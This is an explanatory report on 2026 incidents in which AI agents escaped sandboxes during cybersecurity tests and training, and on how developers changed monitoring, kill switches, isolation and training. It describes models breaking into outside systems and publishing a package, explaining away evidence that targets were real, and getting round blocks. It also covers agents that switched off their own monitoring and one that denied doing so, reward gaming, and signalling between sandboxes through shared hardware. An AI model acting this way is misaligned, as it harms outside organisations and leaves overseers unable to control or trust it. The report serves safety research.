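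Forkast argued that the behaviour Anthropic had disclosed was more complicated than this description allowed. Six weeks after its first post, Anthropic agreed.

### Anthropic's second explanation

In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, where it pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

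In the best-known result, researchers took each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system rather than a simulated one. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated the output as real after only three of its actions, about 1%. It described the output as part of a simulation after 72% of its actions and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

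These two percentages are not quite comparable. The researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question but not the original agent, and an agent busy with a task has little reason to comment on whether every web page is real. Anthropic also ran a fairer comparison, pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That fell to around 15% by about action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, after some 1,400 actions. The bias therefore remained even when the model was asked directly, and it grew as the run went on.

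The long record of earlier work seems to be part of the cause. The system sometimes compresses an agent's history to save space, and after the second compression the model went back to acknowledging possible harm about 40% of the time. Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

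A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because changing the belief often didn't change its actions. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the registry was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

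Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state and found hints of unspoken doubts about the simulation. The company calls this evidence weak because the tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic didn't find that the model knew it was being misleading.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are cut off from the internet, as their prompts state, so an agent that treats everything it meets as part of the exercise will nearly always be right. Like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level, it would be following a cue that had always coincided with the correct one. Anthropic did find training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was fake, but these were only about 0.025% of the total.

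When asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company it was attacking was real, but it also claimed 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted this. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

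### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and reached the wrong answer. It eventually corrected itself and withdrew without being told to, which at first seemed encouraging.

However, when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But a model that has explained away the evidence once may keep doing so, and further actions would then add much less to its chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one run that ended well was poor evidence of a reliable tendency to stop, so it can't support July's suggestion that newer models behave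 better. Google's Gemini also stopped in three cases, again too few to give a rate.

The research model did respond to evidence about whether the situation was real. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. When told it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it also did so in every replay, within four turns of finding its target gone.

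The fourth incident supports the same point. In August, Anthropic found a January run with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 among transcripts that its first search had missed. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. If the command had worked, the break-in might not have happened.

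### What auto mode would have blocked

None of these tests used Claude Code's auto mode, because it blocks too much of what a cybersecurity test requires. Anthropic later ran auto mode's classifier over the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because auto mode is instructed not to block legitimate capture-the-flag exercises, which the research model's run closely resembled.

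These percentages aren't the chances of preventing the harm, because a blocked agent may try something else. In a limited set of replays, Mythos 5 often tried simple variations to get around the block and was blocked again, whereas Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone. Auto mode would also turn to the user once blocks reached the limit of twenty in a session. If 7% of the research model's roughly 1,330 actions were blocked, that would be about 90 blocks, far over the limit. But no user is available to respond during a test that runs unattended for a day or more.

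A different monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the figure rose to about 50%. The monitor had also accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. This is good evidence for withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier, as auto mode does.

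### Misconfiguration or disposition

There is a strong case for blaming the set-up for Anthropic's incidents. All four happened in environments from the same partner, with a false statement in the prompt and no list of permitted targets. Anthropic believes that none would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Small changes to the set-up, such as the operator's note for Opus 4.7 and the way out for the research model, also had large effects on how the models behaved. OpenAI also reports a large effect from changing the set-up. In preliminary experiments, giving its models the software and system prompt that customers get cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

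The best evidence that disposition matters comes from putting different models in the same situation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent could reach the flag only by breaking in. None of the eight production models it tested attacked in any run. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the flawed tasks were 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. Every model faced the same simulated environment, so the difference must come from training.

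The models also behaved differently in simulations of Anthropic's own incidents. In a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are harder to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because in every harmful run the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

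A model's disposition also varies with the situation. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to continue, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. In replays from the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined about 38% of the time. An operator who chose Opus 5 based on the first result would have chosen the model more likely to continue in the second case. Replays like these let researchers measure the problem with m(g), the chance of misusing a particular gap.

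The two explanations are compatible for Anthropic's incidents. A closed network would have prevented the harm with any of these models. Even with the network open, a model could have prevented most of it by stopping at the first clear sign of a real victim. In its July post, Anthropic was right about the network but wrote too little about the models' behavior.

In OpenAI's case, the agents' disposition seems to have mattered more. The test had serious faults, including the impossible tasks and the shared repository, but no administrator had left open a connection to the internet. The agents created the opening themselves by searching for flaws, as training had rewarded them for doing. In the earlier calculation, the policy affected p as well as m. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. California sued OpenAI in November, but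 the state's claims are allegations rather than findings.

### How much the incidents can support

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were involved. Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so the public would probably not know about those cases if Anthropic hadn't searched its records and published what it found. Other developers may have similar records that nobody has searched.

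The METR and Redwood investigation is more independent, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the only account of what happened in training, including the runs in May, comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

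The tests also differ from ordinary use in ways that make harm more likely. The developers asked the agents to attack something, let them work for many hours and removed the filters that ship with their products. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, it also simulated ordinary software and data work that an agent could not finish inside its sandbox. In those simulations, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

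The record is weakest on rates. Claude could have obtained access in 141,006 runs, and six of those were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This can't be taken as the chance that Claude misuses an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't say in how many of the runs the agent noticed a working connection or had any reason to use it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which suggests that such incidents are rare in its records as a whole. The search doesn't show what share of agents would leave a real company alone after finding a way to reach it.

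## How developers changed boundaries and training after the incidents

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the boundaries around their agents and changed parts of the agents' training. Both companies have described these changes at length but have published much less evidence of how well they work, and nearly all of it comes from their own tests.

### OpenAI's offline world

The July agents escaped through a package repository that many sandboxes shared. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reconfigured its research environments to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds even when no task needs them. These changes did not prevent the September escape, in which an agent in training used a network misconfiguration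 to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models now train without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's description of an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where agents can browse, search and use applications. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. They run inside several layers of isolation: a sandbox with restricted permissions, a virtual machine, and then network and cloud boundaries. A process that escapes one layer should still be inside the next.

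OpenAI tested this arrangement with teams of agents built on its best models for cybersecurity. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to signal each other through shared hardware, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and added monitoring for agents that try to collaborate.

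In the statement ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI says its testers found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from the company's monitoring. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitoring would detect. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes the company's broader claim that it can always prevent unauthorised access to the real internet. The tests are good evidence that OpenAI found and repaired serious flaws, but they can't establish how many remain.

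The testers are also existing models, while a training run is meant to produce a better one, which might find flaws they missed. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous testing, and Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the company now requires a simulated attack before every frontier training run. These measures help only if the testers keep up with the model in training.

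### Stopping a run

OpenAI detected the September escape quickly but was slow to stop it. Clubic reports that a highest-priority alert went out less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the agent kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training, so it avoided building on whatever the model had learned from the escape.

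*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced on 9 November to stop research jobs faster. Control Room gives each job an identifier. When the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine rejects the request. A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because engines store recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

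Control Room also *fails closed*: if it stops working, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already covered frontier research at the time of the announcement and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

The design has much in common with Anderson's reference monitor. OpenAI's researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs, so a check placed there could easily be lost. The check is in the inference engines instead, which have fewer and more uniform code paths, and changing a job's code can't remove it. Like any checked interface, this depends on effect exclusivity, because a model running on an engine that doesn't consult Control Room would not be subject to the rule. OpenAI says it continually looks for such models.

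The 35 seconds are only the last part of the total delay, which also includes the time to notice a problem and decide whether to stop the run. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop. According to The Insider, a monitoring model can now order a stop itself. If it had done so at the September alert, the run would have ended after about 13 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

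CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research job itself may continue after it loses access to the model. Programs that the agent has already started might therefore continue too, unless the sandbox ends them, and stopping the agent does not recall a package it has published. CIOL adds that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no rate of false alarms, so the benefit of Control Room is plausible but so far supported only by OpenAI's own claims.

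Control Room also can't act without an alert. In early October, two OpenAI agents doing internal programming work weakened their own monitoring. Clubic reports that one turned off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its monitoring module and later denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

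### Anthropic's added layers

Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But it had overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners.

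Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches evaluations as they run. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape, aggressive probing or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and has unreleased models attack its virtual machines to find weaknesses.

Outside evaluators who test models without the usual cyber safeguards now have to commit to certain practices. They should close the network by default, verify that it is closed before every evaluation, and keep access keys outside the sandbox. Before the evaluation starts, they should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a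 task is impossible.

These practices correspond closely to the faults behind the July incidents. It is less clear whether the new classifier works. While evaluations were paused, Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found that models had used several misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox. In tests that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken through to forbidden outside resources. The search covered runs from before the pause, so it provides evidence about how often sandboxes have gaps, not about whether the classifier works.

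In October, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports this change and says that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented these actions if the agent already had permission to use the web. Removing that permission prevents them in tests, as long as the network stays closed, but does not restrict agents that employees use in their work.

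Anthropic also put a version of its classifier into higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Unlike in an evaluation, the model can learn from a task that ends early in training. The task may receive a low score, which could teach the model either to stay inside the sandbox or to leave without setting off the classifier. Saunders and colleagues' Atari agent learned something like this kind of evasion when it found inputs that defeated its learned blocker. Anthropic has not reported testing whether its modification prevents this.

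### Repairing what training rewards

Some of Anthropic's training changes began before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. One sign was that the model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments that had one. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version of the model.

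By spring, the company was building training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards for cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned those to use only after repairing them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

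Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more severe incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones it had. The experiment with 80 flawed environments supports part of this, because the resulting model attacked simulated systems that production models left alone. However, nobody has trained a production model on the unrepaired mix for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the model from the experiment could look largely normal on broad safety tests. A developer who skipped the repairs might therefore not discover the problem from those tests.

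IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes separate evidence that flawed environments have wide effects. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues trained language models on four "vulnerability games", each with a planted loophole, without telling the models to cheat. In one game, a model graded its own answers with only occasional audits, and it learned to claim that they were right whether or not they were. In another, models altered the field that held their score instead of solving the programming task. Once a model had learned one exploit, it could often transfer it to new tasks or discover other exploits faster, and a second model trained on its outputs also cheated more.

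This is a good reason to remove loopholes even when they look harmless. An agent that exploits a loophole to edit its score in a sealed sandbox damages nothing outside, but it may learn to look for loopholes, including in the sandbox's boundary. The claim about the boundary is an inference, because IBM's models did not face one like it.

### Putting the boundary in the prompt

Anthropic now asks evaluators to tell the model what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which was false in the July incidents. The instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, whereas being told it has no access gives the model a reason to think that the connection is simulated.

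The evidence that stating limits helps is fairly strong by this field's standards. Models were more likely to stay within bounds when given Siren's prompt rules, and also when given scope reminders in replays of Anthropic's incidents. Both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

During training, a written rule can backfire if the reward contradicts it, because the model learns to break rules. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the training prompt strictly forbade cheating, the model became much more prone to other misconduct, such as deception and sabotage, than when the prompt allowed it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with wider wrongdoing.

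The experiment tested cheating on code, so its result may not apply to sandbox boundaries. Still, it suggests that adding the instruction "stay inside the sandbox" to an environment that rewards leaving could be worse than adding nothing, and that developers should fix the reward first.

### Training on staged gaps

Sealing the sandbox better makes training safer, but it also gives the agent fewer chances to learn what to do when it finds a gap. Developers can make up for this by staging a gap inside a second sandbox, rewarding the agent for reporting it and penalising misuse. Anthropic trained its newer models to respect boundaries in a similar way, which may explain much of their improvement in Siren.

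Staged gaps extend the training support only to gaps that someone thought of. They also create a risk that the agent learns to recognise the staging. A third input added to the earlier two-weight model shows how. Let the score for sending a network request be

*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,*

where x₁ is 1 if the task needs a package, x₂ is 1 if there is an open path, and x₃ is 1 if the scene has some feature typical of a staged test, such as a password file in an unlikely place. In ordinary training tasks, x₂ and x₃ are both 0 and the correct score is x₁. In staged tasks all three inputs are 1 and the correct score is 0.

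Training brings w₁ to 1 and w₂ + w₃ to −1, but it doesn't determine w₂ and w₃ individually, because their inputs always appear together. If both weights start at the same value, both end at −0.5. At a real gap without the telltale feature, the score is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so only half of the intended caution carries over. To fix this, the developer has to know which feature the model is using and add scenes that have the feature but no gap, with a correct score of 1. Those examples push w₃ to 0 and w₂ to −1, so the score at a real gap becomes 0.

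In another of IBM's games, language models did learn such cues. The researchers gave models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. Instead of learning which requests were harmful, the models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested ordinary use. IBM's remedies include avoiding hidden correlations in training data and testing models under varied conditions, which amounts to separating w₂ from w₃. The researchers built the correlation into the game on purpose, so the result shows that a model can learn to respond to signs of a test, but not that Anthropic's boundary training has taught Claude to do so.

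### The difference between the copy and the web

An offline world also makes training less like real use. OpenAI builds agents, such as its Dots product, that browse websites and operate applications for people. On the live web, the forms and messages an agent sends may reach real offices and people, but in a stored copy they reach no one. An agent trained on the copy could learn that nothing it does online affects anyone, which would stop being true after release. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it treated a public software registry as part of the exercise.

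An offline copy of the web also lets a developer penalise an agent for submitting a harmful form without letting it harm real people. If the agent can't tell the copy from the live web, what it learned should carry over. How much is lost by training offline therefore depends on how many differences the agent notices and on whether the developer scores harm to imaginary people as if they were real. UNN, relaying a report by TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well offline training works compared with training on the open internet.

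### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI wants to collect the evidence about each run in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea earlier, during training, and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

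OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case to run under Control Room, and the case for frontier runs includes large-scale attacks by OpenAI's own models.

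The requirement makes someone write the argument down, which would have helped in May and June, when different teams at OpenAI each saw part of the problem. But approval doesn't make the argument sound. A case that rests on a sealed network can be supported by configuration checks and attack tests, while one that rests on the model's conduct needs an assumption about gaps that nobody has tested, and writing that assumption down isn't evidence for it.

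OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company combines alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to release. OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face break-in showed sandboxing alone to be insufficient for highly capable models. During training, the model stays offline. Once employees start using it, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

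The model therefore first encounters the live web just as its containment becomes looser. This is hard to avoid if the product is an agent that works on the live web, but it makes the first weeks of internal use an important test, because an agent that learned the wrong lesson offline may not show it any earlier.

### How much should rest on the boundary

Some engineers would rely entirely on the boundary. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* treats an agent as untrusted code and argues that a proper sandbox replaces trust in the agent with trust in a specification, which people can check. Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a much stricter design called Guillotine, by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. They treat advanced AI as potentially rogue and would run it under a hypervisor with no outside network connection, hardware-enforced limits, and fail-safes like those of a nuclear power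 plant.

The best argument for this position is that it doesn't require anyone to predict how a policy generalises. Its supporters can also say that OpenAI's failure in July came from not practising it. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) recounts that when OpenAI rebuilt its package repository in early July, it left unpatched a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

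Green says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and not all of his evidence favours the boundary. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If the shared channel is email or a messaging app and the recipients are people's personal assistants, he argues, the conditions exist for a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. Isolating each agent wouldn't stop this, because reading messages is part of an assistant's job. Green adds that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

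Strict isolation also makes research harder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by UNN, says that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubts that this would be worthwhile if only one company did it. An OpenAI security engineer said that training runs need many tools and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change environments. OpenAI's compromise is to keep researchers connected and the models offline. This suits training, where models don't need to act on real systems, but deployed agents do. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an agent that could call the right service for gym reservations, but whose permissions didn't specify whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox can't set that limit, because it controls only whether the agent can reach the service.

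A second position is that the boundary should enforce exact rules and the model should handle whatever requires judgement. Watanabe argues for this division, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes something close to it. Its first line of defence is training the model to be aligned, and its second is measures such as access control and monitoring, which should limit the harm if the first fails. The argument for relying on the model is that no list of rules is complete. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down", which a boundary can't enforce.

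The same determination to finish a task that leads an agent to test a boundary can also make its judgement fail. OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The two agents that weakened their monitoring in October had thought about the safeguards and still decided wrongly. But "do not change your own monitoring" is an exact rule that OpenAI could have enforced with a permission limit, so the boundary was in the wrong place, which is not a reason to avoid setting one.

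Others regard containment as temporary, needed only until developers have better reasons to trust the model. This is roughly OpenAI's stated plan for the offline world, which Engadget reports the company will keep until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". The argument has some force, because agents are useful mainly for what they do outside a sandbox, and OpenAI says that hardening its research environments has brought great cost and delay. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, so defences would improve along with the models they contain.

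But OpenAI hasn't said which improvements would be enough, and a developer can drop a temporary limit whenever it becomes inconvenient if there is no set condition for ending it. The necessary improvements might also become harder to achieve. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If trust in a model depends on being able to monitor it, developers may have the least reason to lift containment for the models that would benefit most from open access.
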